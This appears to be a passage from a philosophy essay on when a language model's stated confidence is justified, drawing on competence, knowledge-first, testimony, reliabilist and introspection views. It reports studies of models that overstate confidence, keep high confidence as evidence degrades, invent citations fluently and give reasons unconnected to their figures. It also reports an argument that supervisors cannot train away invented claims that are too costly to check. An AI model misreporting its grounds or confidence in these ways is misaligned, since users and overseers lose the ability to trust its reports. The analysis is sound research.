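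A good driver doesn't have to drive well in a hurricane. According to Sosa, this is because a community's interests help settle which conditions matter for a competence. People care how well others see when they are sober and the light is good, so competent eyesight means seeing well in those conditions. Gómez Alonso adds that these interests only select which disposition people talk about, and that the driver has the disposition regardless of anyone's interests.

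The natural candidate for the seat of a language model's competence is its trained weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model's shape would include decoding settings such as temperature, how much hidden reasoning it is allowed, and how much of its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) a long session has filled. Its situation would include the prompt, the tools and the software project.

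Kelp separates shape from situation by asking whether the agent can still exercise her ability. An archer who is too drunk to shoot in her usual way can't exercise hers, so sobriety is a matter of shape. If someone destroys the target while the arrow is in the air, she has exercised her ability and still missed, so an intact target is a matter of situation. By this test, a temperature so high that the output turns to noise is a failure of shape. A false bug description is a failure of situation, because the model can still estimate its chances in its usual way and get a competent but inaccurate figure.

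The test is harder to apply when a long session has pushed the bug description out of the context window and the model writes a figure based on what is left. The answer depends on what counts as the same way of producing a figure. *Knowing Without Having the Competence to Do So* shows why a way can't be described too narrowly. If "drawing the bow to exactly this tension and releasing at exactly this angle" were a way of shooting, everyone would be a competent archer. The same problem arises for process reliabilism, which has to specify which type of process a single run belongs to.

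The division also affects how to interpret failures. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* argues that a machine may fail an image classification test because of superficial limits on showing what it can do. Similarly, a model allowed to report its confidence only as "high" or "low" cannot show that it distinguishes a 60% chance from an 80% one.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

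An Olympic archer has to shoot at the target in front of her, but a hunter chooses her shots. In Marshall's *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), Sosa imagines a huntress, Diana, who shoots at distant prey in poor light and a strong wind. She is so skilled that she hits it. The shot is apt, but she chose it badly, because it was very likely to miss.

Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. For reflective knowledge, the thinker must also aptly judge that her belief is apt. In the best case, which he calls knowing full well, this further judgement guides the belief. Diana would do the equivalent when hunting if she shot only when she competently judged that her skill, shape and situation gave her a good enough chance of hitting her target.

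When the coding model states its confidence before attempting a repair, it makes a judgement of this kind in numerical form, about whether its skill will be enough for this bug. If it writes "90%" when it had a 10% chance of completing the repair, and then completes it skilfully, the patch is apt even though the estimate was rash.

Sosa also distinguishes a judgement from a guess. A quiz contestant tries to give the right answer but thinks she is guessing, whereas someone making a judgement tries to be right through competence. The confidence an AI system reports after answering can mark this difference. A system that labels its answer "30%" is offering something close to the contestant's guess, while one that labels it "95%" is offering a judgement.

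According to Sosa, the hunter's full aim is to shoot if and only if the shot would be apt. She can fail by taking hopeless shots or by passing up good ones. If she shot only at targets a foot away, she would almost never miss, but her competence would be unimpressive. Similarly, a model that attempted only one-line repairs could be right nearly every time it reported 95% confidence, but a developer would learn little about what it can do.

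A confidence report is also an attempt, with its own standard of accuracy. It calls for competence at estimating, which is different from competence at repairing software, so a strong programmer can be a poor judge of her own chances of success.

Competence theorists disagree about how much lucky surroundings matter. In a well-known case, a man looks at the only real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. He believes he sees a barn, and he is right because his eyesight is good. In the interview, Sosa grants the man animal knowledge but denies that the man knows full well, because his assumption that he is well placed to tell is right only by accident. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, by 2021 Sosa was willing to grant the man reflective knowledge too. Kelp thinks the man doesn't know at all, and treats the case as an objection to the usual version of the theory.

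Suppose nearly all of a company's test suites are broken, so that even correct patches fail, but a coding model happens to get the one project where the tests work. It reports a 90% chance that its patch will pass, and the figure is right. On Sosa's view, the accuracy of this estimate can be credited to the model's competence. But a developer who is about to give the model another project still has reason to worry that its next estimate will be wrong, because the tests there are broken.

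### Two models that say "80%"

Calling a report competent requires saying what it is an attempt to do. For Sosa, the attempt need not be intentional. The visual system aims to represent a person's surroundings accurately because that is its function. Training could plausibly give a model's confidence reports a function too. If developers reward a model for figures that match its success rate, the function of its reports is to match that rate. But if the model learned to write "80%" only by predicting human text, the function is to produce likely text.

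A model may be excellent at producing likely text, but estimating its own chances of success is a different ability. Kelp describes a basketball player who shoots from the three-point line using a method that works well close to the basket. She exercises an ability to score, but it is the wrong one for this shot, so the shot is not competent. Similarly, a model asked to estimate its own chances exercises the wrong ability if it writes whatever figure a person would write.

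Suppose two coding models each write "80%" about the same bug, and each succeeds with 80% of bugs like this one. The habit model writes "80%" before every job. The signal model's figure follows something in its network that varies with the likelihood of error, so it would have written "30%" for a repair that needed a server the company had shut down and "98%" for a missing comma. Both models are right about this bug, but the habit model is right because the bug happens to fit the figure it always gives. Only the signal model's report is apt, because it is right as a result of the model's sensitivity to how hard the bug is.

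Neither this one report nor a hundred reports about equally difficult bugs would distinguish the two models. The difference between them shows when the difficulty varies. Gómez Alonso notes that, for Sosa, the degree of a competence depends on a wide range of possible shots. Experiments on what produces real systems' reports would have to determine which model those systems resemble.

Sosa's remarks about testimony help us assess models that copy their confidence from calibrated people. He describes an expert guiding the hand of a beginner at archery. The beginner may cause the shot by deciding when to let go, but if the expert controls the direction of the arrow and the tension of the bow, the beginner gets no credit for the hit. People who believe what others tell them get some credit, as long as they contribute to the belief's correctness and not just its existence. They may do this simply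 by listening carefully. Sosa compares them to a receiver who shares the credit for a touchdown with the quarterback and the linemen.

A model that copies human confidence could therefore earn part of the credit if, for example, it recognises which of the many figures people have written fits its own answer. The habit model only produces the figure "80%". Sosa finds the same idea in Aristotle, who observed that people can write something grammatical by chance or under someone else's supervision, but are proficient only if they do it from their own knowledge of grammar.

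### What makes a single "70%" accurate

Sosa built his theory for beliefs, which are true or false, just as an arrow hits or misses. Extending it to confidence requires a standard of success for a single probability, because the outcome of one repair can't show that a confidence of 70% was correct.

Suppose a model says "70%" about a repair, and everything in the bug description and its training supports that figure. At this company, however, such repairs succeed only 40% of the time because of internal tools that the model has no information about. This repair works. There are three ways to assess the report:

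- **Closeness to the outcome.** The squared distance is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, which is fairly good. It would have been 0.49 if the repair had failed.
- **Fit with the evidence.** The report is exactly right.
- **Fit with a long-run frequency.** The report is 30 points too high.

If a report's success is measured by its closeness to the outcome, success depends on what happened. But a reckless model that wrote "100%" would then have scored perfectly, though its estimate was worse. A yes-or-no version of the measure could count a report as accurate whenever it gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. A perfect estimator would then fail on 30% of its "70%" reports, with nothing wrong in its skill, shape or situation, and a report of "50%" for a fair coin could never succeed. Pettigrew's theory avoids these results by using expected accuracy, but it then no longer judges a report by how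 this particular repair turned out.

If a report is accurate when it fits the evidence, it can be accurate whatever the outcome. It can also be accurate by luck, as when the habit model writes its usual figure about a bug and the evidence happens to support that figure. But this standard makes accuracy and adroitness nearly the same, because competent use of the evidence will almost always produce a figure that fits the evidence. The model in the example would count as completely successful although it was misled about its chances.

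Another problem is that competence may affect what a thinker's evidence supports. Kearl (2023), in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, imagines two birdwatchers who hear the same song. Neil, a novice, infers that it comes from a predatory bird, while Ed, an expert, infers only that it comes from a predatory bird or a mimic. Both inferences seem reasonable. Evidentialists, who hold that evidence alone determines which inferences are justified, can reply that Ed's background knowledge about mimics gives him more evidence.

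Kearl accepts that reply for expertise that people learn, but not for basic competences such as reasoning from past cases to new ones, which people need before they can learn anything by reasoning. In his example, Moe knows that an urn holds 100 balls and sees that the first 99 are black. Trusted colleagues persuade him, wrongly, that this doesn't make the last one likely to be black. He still concludes that it is black. Kearl doesn't call Moe fully rational, but he thinks Moe gets something right and is clearly competent at this kind of reasoning, even without a belief linking the 99 balls to the last. If so, the correct figure depends on the competence to judge the evidence as well as on the evidence itself, and that competence is poorly defined as the ability to reach figures that fit the evidence.

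The long-run frequency is the share of repairs of this kind that the model completes, a fact about the world that one lucky or unlucky repair does not change. Under this standard, a competent report can still be wrong. In the example, the model handled its evidence well and was wrong because of its situation, like the archer whose arrow the wind blows away. This standard treats "70%" as an ordinary belief that the chance is 70%, which is either true or false. But each repair belongs to many kinds, with different success rates. If the kind is "all repairs", the habit model is always accurate. If the kind is so narrow that it contains only this repair, the frequency is just this repair's outcome again.

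Even so, frequency suits Sosa's scheme best, because a competent attempt must be able to achieve accuracy or miss it. Fit with the evidence better describes what makes estimating adroit. Closeness to the outcome is still a good way to score large numbers of reports.

### Competences to know

Some philosophers think that belief aims at knowledge, not just truth. *Knowing Without Having the Competence to Do So* discusses one of the cases behind this proposal. It is like the case of the man who mistakes a dog for a sheep, except that the dog is a sheepdog that would not be in the field without a sheep. The man's belief that there is a sheep in the field could not easily have been false, but he still lacks knowledge. Lisa Miracchi, who devised the case, concludes that the relevant competences are competences to know. Sosa can reply that a perceptual belief must rest on an apt experience, and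 this man's experience is not apt because it represents a dog as a sheep.

Miracchi (2015), in *Competent Perspectives and the New Evil Demon Problem*, says that exercising a competence to know can either succeed and produce knowledge or fail, which she calls a degenerate exercise. A belief is justified if it is an exercise of either kind. A justified false belief is therefore a failed exercise of a competence that was likely to produce knowledge. Kelp also explains justified belief by an ability to know that can fail.

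The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* explains that Miracchi and Kelp disagree about beliefs formed in unsuitable surroundings. Someone who grew up among beeches and can recognise them moves to a place that has only elms. She doesn't know this, and elms look the same to her as beeches, so when she sees an elm she believes it is a beech. Miracchi's theory counts the belief as unjustified because it requires that using the ability make knowledge likely where the thinker actually is, but Kelp's counts it as justified because it requires only an ability that works in suitable conditions.

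The two theories also differ on the two identical copies of the coding model, one working on familiar projects and the other at a company where most of its patches fail. On Miracchi's theory, only the report from the copy on familiar projects is justified, while on Kelp's theory both copies' reports can be. So requiring a report to come from a competence doesn't settle whether its justification depends on present reliability.

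Silva (2016), in *Knowing How to Put Knowledge First in the Theory of Justification*, suggests that a belief is justified when it results from using one's knowledge of how to find something out, such as whether a tap is leaking. His first formulation required the method to yield knowledge in the thinker's present circumstances. This ruled out justified false beliefs, so he then allowed methods that yield knowledge in other circumstances. Similarly, a pilot can use her knowledge of how to fly a plane in a simulator, though not in an unrelated activity such as dancing. The method need not be able to yield knowledge of the particular claim. If the logician Frege tells a student that a necessarily false statement is a logical truth, she can be justified in believing it, because trusting good testimony is a way of learning other things.

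Silva adds a condition relating the thinker's actual circumstances to those in which her method works. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, she must not be justified in thinking that she is badly placed to gain knowledge. This condition deals with defeaters. Suppose someone sees a red wall in normal light, and an apparently reliable person tells her, falsely, that red lamps are shining on it. Her belief that the wall is red still comes from a competence, so Miracchi's and Kelp's theories seem to count it as justified. Miracchi and Kelp might answer that using the ability depends on the absence of such warnings. Silva's condition directly implies the expected result, that the belief isn't justified. It would also explain why a model shouldn't go on writing "90%" after a credible notice that its testing tool is faulty, even if the notice is mistaken.

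The three knowledge-first theories require more of a model than Sosa's does. On those theories, if language models cannot know anything, their confidence reports are never justified. On Sosa's theory, a model needs only a competence to get things right. *Knowing Without Having the Competence to Do So* denies that knowing requires a competence to know. A person who usually goes wrong in very long deductions may follow the rules at every step of one, and so know its conclusion.

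### Can something that is not an agent have a competence?

Against Sosa, Miracchi argues that treating aims as biological functions turns knowers into "mere machines" with reliable connections to the world. On her theory, the aim of a belief is mental. Competent thinkers are drawn to certain ways of reasoning because those are ways of knowing, and they take objections and counterevidence seriously from their own perspective. If competence requires this, the signal model may be only an instrument that gives accurate readings.

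Sosa can answer that much human perception involves competence even though it works without any intention to get things right. Ordinary objects have dispositions too, and Gómez Alonso points out that a glass is still fragile when wrapped in styrofoam. A function adds a standard of success, which gives us a reason to call some dispositions competences.

This answer works better for simple beliefs than for judgements. Sosa says that a person making a judgement intentionally aims to be right through competence. A model without intentions might therefore have competences at the animal level but make no judgements in his sense. This matters for confidence reports because they assess the model's own chances of success. A system could perform a functional version of that assessment by using an error signal to decide whether to attempt a task, but counting this as judgement would extend Sosa's theory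 beyond what he says.

Miracchi leaves open whether artificial systems can qualify. In *A competence framework for artificial intelligence research* (2019), she proposes a framework for research on artificial agents that would have minds in the sense that humans and animals do, which she contrasts with building tools.

### The deceived duplicate

A competence theorist can say more than a simple reliabilist about the duplicate deceived by a demon. If the demon has only just put her brain in a vat, she may still have her skill and be in good shape, and lack only a suitable situation. Her beliefs are then competent but false. A coding model moved into a faked software environment would be in a similar position.

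It is less clear that the deception leaves her abilities intact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to a gymnast who has lost a leg and can no longer do a backflip. A brain without eyes may likewise have lost the ability to know things by sight. Silva's theory avoids this problem because the gymnast still knows how to do a backflip. Similarly, a coding model that has lost access to its testing tool might still know how to check a patch.

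A brain that has always been in a vat is a harder case. Kelp suggests that genuine abilities are relative to the conditions in which their owner acquired them, by learning or natural selection. Such a brain acquired its habits under deception, so it seems to have no ability to learn about the ordinary world by sight. For a model, the corresponding conditions are those of its training. If one model were trained on real projects and another only on faked ones, and they happened to end up with the same weights, only the first would have the competence. This conflicts with the intuition that identical thinkers are equally reasonable.

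Miracchi accepts part of that intuition. She says that a careful reasoner's deceived duplicate lacks the justification that comes from a reliable connection to the world, but is still rational because she properly values what it takes to know in forming her beliefs. Miracchi compares her with the duplicate of a well-meaning person who reasons badly without realising it. Both duplicates are deceived and think they are reasoning well, but the careful one is better off, so feeling that everything is in order is not enough for rationality.

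### Does the view collapse into reliabilism?

Sosa first presented his idea as a kind of reliabilism, and for justification alone it differs little from reliabilism, since an adroit belief comes from a reliable disposition in the thinker. Norman, the reliable clairvoyant, seems to have such a disposition, so his groundless belief about the President would count as competent. Kelp's requirement about how people acquire abilities might exclude him, but reliabilists can add a similar one.

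The views differ more clearly over what gets the credit for a reliable report. Suppose a model writes "90%" before every repair, and a separate program replaces that figure with the success rate for similar bugs in the developer's log. The figures the developer sees are reliable, and a process reliabilist can count the model and the program together as a reliable process. On a competence view, the model's own report is not adroit, because the competence belongs to the program, to the combined system, or to the developer who built it. The difference matters little to her while the program is running, but it does matter if she moves the model to a project without the program. A competence in the model's weights would move with it, although it would still need suitable conditions there.

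## The view that a report is testimony and must answer to reasons

On the reliabilist view, a model can be justified in writing "95% sure" even if it can't tell the developer why. Those who hold the testimony view deny this. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper about models that take images as well as text, calls it a category error to judge such a sentence by calibration. The paper argues that calibration suits signals that work like measurements, such as the probabilities a network computes for each possible label of a picture. "I'm 95% sure" is instead testimony, a speech act, and whoever performs it must give the hearer reasons and respond to challenges.

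### Why a stated figure is more than a reading

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished between the words a speaker utters, what she does in uttering them, and their effect on the hearer. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) applies this distinction to language models. When a model without access to a calendar says that a meeting is at three, it utters a sentence, makes an assertion, and leads the user to rely on it. To assert something is to present oneself as well placed to know it, which a mere source of information, such as a thermometer, does not do.

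The argument is strongest when the hearer has no record of the model's past reports. Calibration is a property of many reports, and a developer who is new to a model has only one. She can still ask why the model is 95% sure. If it answers that the error message names a misspelt variable on line 40, she can check that line. She may also know that another team rewrote the file that morning, and hearing the model's reason lets her see that this is relevant.

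The paper on perceptual testimony proposes three norms for trusting such reports. The first is sensitivity to defeaters, which are information that removes or weakens a justification. If the developer mentions that the company has shut down the server the test needs, the model should lower its figure. The second is a link between reasons and confidence. If the misspelt variable was the model's main reason and line 40 turns out to be fine, the model should revise its "95%". The third is coherence across modalities, meaning that what a model says in words should fit what it takes from an image, such as a screenshot of the failing test.

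The norms do not presuppose that models have minds. DeVilling assesses outputs by whether they function as claims to knowledge. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, likewise ask only whether a system's outputs function as if the system had the relevant properties.

### Confidence as the picture gets worse

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* includes a small test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 30 images. The test involved adding noise, covering parts of the picture, challenging the model in text, and pressuring it without offering a reason. Claude gave specific reasons that referred to what it could see, but under mild degradation its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even though the evidence it cited had become weaker. A human witness who said she was 98% sure of a car's make, even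 though fog hid half the car, would have to explain why the fog made no difference.

A test of one model on thirty images can illustrate this failure, but it is too small to show how common the failure is. Mild noise is also not always a defeater. If a model recognises dogs as often in slightly grainy images as in clear ones, its stated confidence should not change. In this test, however, the model was also overconfident by ordinary calibration measures, so its high confidence did not simply reflect an ability to recognise noisy images.

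Larger studies have found related problems. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked three models for their confidence about corrupted images. The models estimated their uncertainty less accurately as the corruption got worse, and they were overconfident in most of the experiments. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models answering yes-or-no questions about images could also choose "unknown", but most of the models rarely did, even when the visual evidence was extremely weak or absent. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compares eight ways of estimating uncertainty across 12 models that answer medical questions about images. When the researchers hid the correct option in multiple-choice questions, accuracy collapsed but the uncertainty estimates barely changed.

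Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, found that newer and larger models handled ambiguous and anomalous images better than earlier ones did. Insensitivity to weak evidence may therefore be a fault of particular models rather than a consequence of stating confidence in words.

### Confidence and written evidence

With text, researchers can vary the evidence more precisely. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions about science, trivia and arithmetic, with or without a passage of evidence. They compared the models' confidence with what Bayesian epistemology requires. Write P(H | θ) for the probability of a hypothesis H given background knowledge θ, and P(H | E, θ) for its probability once evidence E is added. Supporting evidence should raise the probability, conflicting evidence should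 lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it where it was:

P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ) if E supports H,

P(H | E, θ) < P(H | θ) if E conflicts with H,

P(H | E, θ) = P(H | θ) if E is irrelevant to H.

Some of their results for stated confidence are below. Each cell has average confidence first and accuracy second, in per cent.

| Evidence supplied | GPT-3.5, science | GPT-3.5, arithmetic | GPT-4o, science |
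|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 67 | 74 / 8 | 93 / 73 |
| Supporting | 94 / 84 | 100 / 95 | 99 / 92 |
| Conflicting | 83 / 57 | 93 / 2 | 88 / 68 |
| Irrelevant | 71 / 53 | 77 / 7 | 86 / 70 |

Supporting evidence raised stated confidence every time. Conflicting evidence had no consistent effect, and only GPT-4o lowered its stated confidence significantly. After reading a false explanation, GPT-3.5's confidence in arithmetic rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. However, the models answered the questions again in each condition, so the two confidence figures may be for different answers. If so, GPT-3.5 did respond to the passage, but gullibly, accepting a bad argument and becoming confident in its conclusion. Stated confidence was also higher when the passage cited a reputable authority than when it cited an anonymous post, but accuracy was not.

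The effect of irrelevant evidence is where the testimony view and reliabilism come apart. A passage about something else is no reason to doubt an answer, so a witness who became less sure on reading it would be responding badly. But GPT-3.5 also got fewer science questions right after reading irrelevant passages. Its accuracy and its average confidence both fell by 14 points. A reliabilist can say that the model was distracted and that its figures rightly fell. That defence works only on average, since the calibration error computed from bins rose from 0.18 to 0.26. (Both models are from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers say little about current systems.)

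### Training that rewards sounding sure

DeVilling thinks that a common training method makes models bad witnesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. According to DeVilling, raters tend to prefer full and confident answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound sure whether or not they have grounds. He calls the result a "polite liar", but the fault he means is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter wants to impress an audience and doesn't care what the truth is, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

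In one of his examples, a model asked for the time in Tokyo gives it to the minute, then apologises and withdraws the answer when the user points out that it has no clock. The lack of a clock was already a defeater when the model first answered, so it did not need the user to supply one. The apology also does not show that the model was weighing reasons, because a model trained to please might back down whenever the user sounds displeased. A test of defeater-sensitivity therefore needs a condition in which the user applies pressure without giving a reason.

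DeVilling also argues against calibration. In his example, a model's internal confidence is 70% on each of 50 trivia questions and it gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", readers who take the replies at face value are misled 15 times. This shows that good internal probabilities do not make a speaker honest, but not that calibration is the wrong standard for the words themselves. If a reader treats a flat assertion as a report of nearly 100% confidence, the spoken calibration error is about 0.3, whereas it would be zero if the model said "70%" each time.

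His remedy is to reward a model for keeping the ratio

Φ = expressed confidence / evidential support

close to 1. A value far above 1 is overreach, and one far below 1 is excessive diffidence. DeVilling admits that nobody yet has a good measure of evidential support. Counting how much an answer overlaps with retrieved sources, for example, depends on the quality of the sources. His paper reports no experiments, and its causal claim depends on what raters actually reward, which developers can change. If he is right about raters, though, the testimony view has a problem of its own, because people can prefer persuasive reasons just as they prefer confident figures.

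### What a hearer can tell from text alone

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked how much a reader can learn about a model's grounds from its words alone. They questioned four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (small by current standards) about common facts, about surprising truths, such as the cube-shaped droppings of wombats, and about things that do not exist, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The models stated the highest confidence on the plausible inventions. Their stated confidence predicted which answers were right with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so a reader who trusted it would do worse than one who ignored it. A reader who knew this could treat lower confidence as a sign of a correct answer and get an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.72.

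They also prove two theorems. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In world B there is no such study, and an honest model declines to answer. Let honesty require the right response with probability at least 1 − ε. A model that has only the question to go on behaves identically in both worlds, so to be honest in both it would need

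P(answer) + P(decline) ≥ 2(1 − ε).

If ε is below 0.5, the right-hand side is greater than 1, which is impossible for two exclusive responses.

The proof is sound but covers less than it seems to. A real model is trained on data that would probably differ depending on whether the study existed, so it has evidence beyond the question itself. The definition of honesty also excludes graded reports. A model that says it is 40% sure such a study exists might be doing as well as anyone could with its information.

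The second theorem is about training a model on a supervisor's rewards. If checking a plausible claim takes too much work, the supervisor sees the same text whether the claim is true or invented, so she gives it the same reward. Training on her rewards therefore cannot teach the model to make the claim only when it is true. Adding judges who read only the previous judge's verdict doesn't help, because none of them gets any new information. The result depends entirely on how much work checking takes. It doesn't apply to a developer who can run tests on a patch, but it may apply to someone asking about an obscure medieval charter.

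Mason and Anand's own way out is to give the hearer more than text. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities p_k,

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

is low when one token dominates and high when many are in contention. Entropy separated good answers from bad with an AUROC of 0.757, while no feature of the text that they tried exceeded 0.70. They then simulated a supervisor who can check only some of the outputs, on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Without checks the system's accuracy was 75.8%. Checking the 30% of outputs that looked most suspicious raised it to 87.6% if she picked them by length, since inventions tend to be wordy, and to 90.2% if she picked them by entropy. So text does carry information about the model's grounds, though less than the probabilities behind it.

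Entropy failed to identify invented citations. The models produced them fluently and with low entropy, while real citations, which depend on specific details, had higher entropy. This matters for the testimony view because a citation is a standard way to back up a claim. When a hearer asks for reasons, the model can invent them as easily as it invented the figure. The reasons help her if she can check them, as with line 40, but otherwise they may only make her more confident.

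### Indicators outside the system

One response is to base trust on evidence that does not come from the model. Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, develops process reliabilism in this direction. Goldman's theory asks whether a process is in fact reliable. Durán asks what entitles people to treat an algorithm as reliable, given that they often can't follow its workings. His answer is a set of reliability indicators, of which there are three groups:

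- technical robustness, such as validation against independent data and a history of successful use
- fit with scientific practice, including the expertise of the people who built the system and the agreement of its outputs with established knowledge
- acceptance by a community after open debate

No single indicator guarantees reliability, and their weight depends on the use.

Durán argues that accuracy alone is not enough to justify believing a network's output. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On about 1,850 identity photographs, it reached an AUROC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so the network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's classification justifies anyone in believing that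 a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories had no connection to any accepted theory of it.

A simple reliabilist could reach the same verdict for a different reason. A score on one collection of photographs is weak evidence of how the network would do elsewhere, and what is known about crime gives strong reason to expect it to do badly. On this reading, Durán's wider indicators are evidence about reliability rather than an addition to it. His example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, fits this reading. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best judgement.

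On this theory, the developer should look beyond the coding model's statement that it is "90% sure" and ask whether anyone has compared such figures with results on projects like hers, whether the figures vary with the things engineers know make bugs hard, and whether people other than the vendor have examined the tests. She doesn't need an explanation from the model to answer these questions.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, extend the approach to people and AI systems working together. Their additional indicator is whether the pair has made fewer errors than either partner alone. This indicator is also limited, since a pair that is wrong 38% of the time meets it if the human alone is wrong 45% of the time and the system alone 40%. The comparison also requires knowing the right answers, so the developer cannot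 use it to decide whether to accept the patch in front of her.

### When to defer

Even with good evidence that the model is reliable, the developer has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Some philosophers hold that an authority's verdict should replace a layperson's reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) presents their main argument, which is based on track records. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the model is right 90% of the time and the developer 70%, and that their errors are independent. Then only the model is right in 27% of cases, and only the developer in 7%. So when they disagree, the model is right about 79% of the time, and the developer loses accuracy by following her own judgement unless she has some way to identify the exceptions.

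Lange's account tells her where to look for them. She should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

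The last of these applies if she knows that the test server is gone and the model lacks this information. The default also lapses if nobody keeps checking the system's reliability. Lange expects few current systems to qualify, though he thinks some narrow tools for reading medical images come close. One difficulty, he says, is that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that would warn a user of trouble. Stated confidence could provide such a warning, but only if it fell when the evidence got weaker.

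Karnatak and colleagues place more of the burden on the system. In their view, it should signal its limits in a way that tells users what to do about them, and keep doing so throughout a conversation, including when users ask for confirmation. Users should also be able to see what supports a claim and contest it. They treat these conditions as separate from accuracy, since a system can overstate its certainty about a correct answer or properly flag an invented one as unverified.

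Developers have also written down norms of honesty. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic treats honesty as part of its model's ethics and says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" with "high standards of honesty". People expect honesty from speakers, not from instruments, though a company could train for it by rewarding calibrated confidence estimates.

### The reliabilist's reply

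A reliabilist can accept nearly all of these norms but deny that they are independent of accuracy. A model that ignores defeaters will be wrong more often when they are present, and its confidence figures will be worse at separating good answers from bad ones. Goldman already required thinkers to use the reliable processes available to them, and on Tang's theory, a confidence that ignores part of the thinker's evidence is faulty. On this reply, the test on 30 images revealed an ordinary fault that would show up if calibration were scored separately for each level of noise instead of averaged over all the images.

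The remedy for miscalibration may also be ordinary. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) found severe miscalibration in models that handle images. To make models more sensitive to visual input, they propose training on pairs of clean and noisy versions of the same picture, with a reward based on confidence. The method does not require a model to defend its confidence figures. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, also start from reliabilism, but they want trustworthy systems to be falsifiable and to show intellectual virtues as well as competence.

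The norm that confidence must be linked to reasons is the hardest for a reliabilist to accommodate. Suppose a model's "90%" is accurate in every condition, but the reason it offers played no part in producing that figure. The reliabilist can say that the model has made two reports, an accurate one about how likely it is to be right and a false one about why it gave the figure. That seems right, since it faults the stated reason and not the figure. But it also implies that a model that gave the same figure without a reason would have done nothing wrong, which a defender of the testimony view will not accept.

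The reliabilist has the stronger case on whether the model itself is justified. If a model gave no reasons, but its figures fell whenever the evidence weakened and held steady under pressure that came with no new evidence, it is hard to see what its "90%" would lack, except an explanation that someone might want. The developer needs more to be justified in relying on that figure. Without a record of the model's earlier estimates, she cannot tell it from a model that writes "90%" every time, and the figure will not show her that the model assumed the test server was running. A stated reason can reveal that assumption and let her correct the estimate. The reliabilist may add that the reason was valuable because it made her more accurate, but she could not have got that accuracy from the figure alone.

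## The view that a model must have inside access to itself

"I will probably fix this bug" and "most coding models would probably fix this bug" are different claims, though a model might put either at 90%. A developer who sees only the 90% can't tell which judgement it came from. On the inside-access view, the model's report is justified as self-knowledge only if it draws on something an outsider lacks.

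The idea comes from the philosophy of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers accept that people can grasp their own mental states in a way that nobody else can, which is called privileged access. Philosophers traditionally pictured it as an inward gaze, and "introspection" literally means looking within. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger as an example. A hungry person knows that she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, while other people have to rely on her expression, her words or a physiological measurement.

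People have many justified beliefs about themselves that don't come from introspection, such as beliefs about their height. Requiring inside access for every justified report about oneself would therefore be too strict. The requirement is more plausible for the special authority that people grant to someone who says how sure she is, because they assume she has consulted her own state of mind rather than statistics on how people like her tend to perform.

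### How much access counts

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection. A model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model, and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition doesn't require the model's access to be private.

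Comșa and Shanahan apply their standard for introspection to two cases involving Google's Gemini models. In one, a model wrote a short poem about elephants and then said its creative process had included reading the poem aloud several times. It couldn't read aloud, and its description most plausibly copied what human writers say, so Comșa and Shanahan don't count it as introspection. In the other case, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and used it to judge whether its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, found the sentence plain and factual, and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence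 and the model based its answer on that sentence. They suggest that a model would also be introspecting if it drew several answers to a question, compared them, and reported less confidence the more the answers differed.

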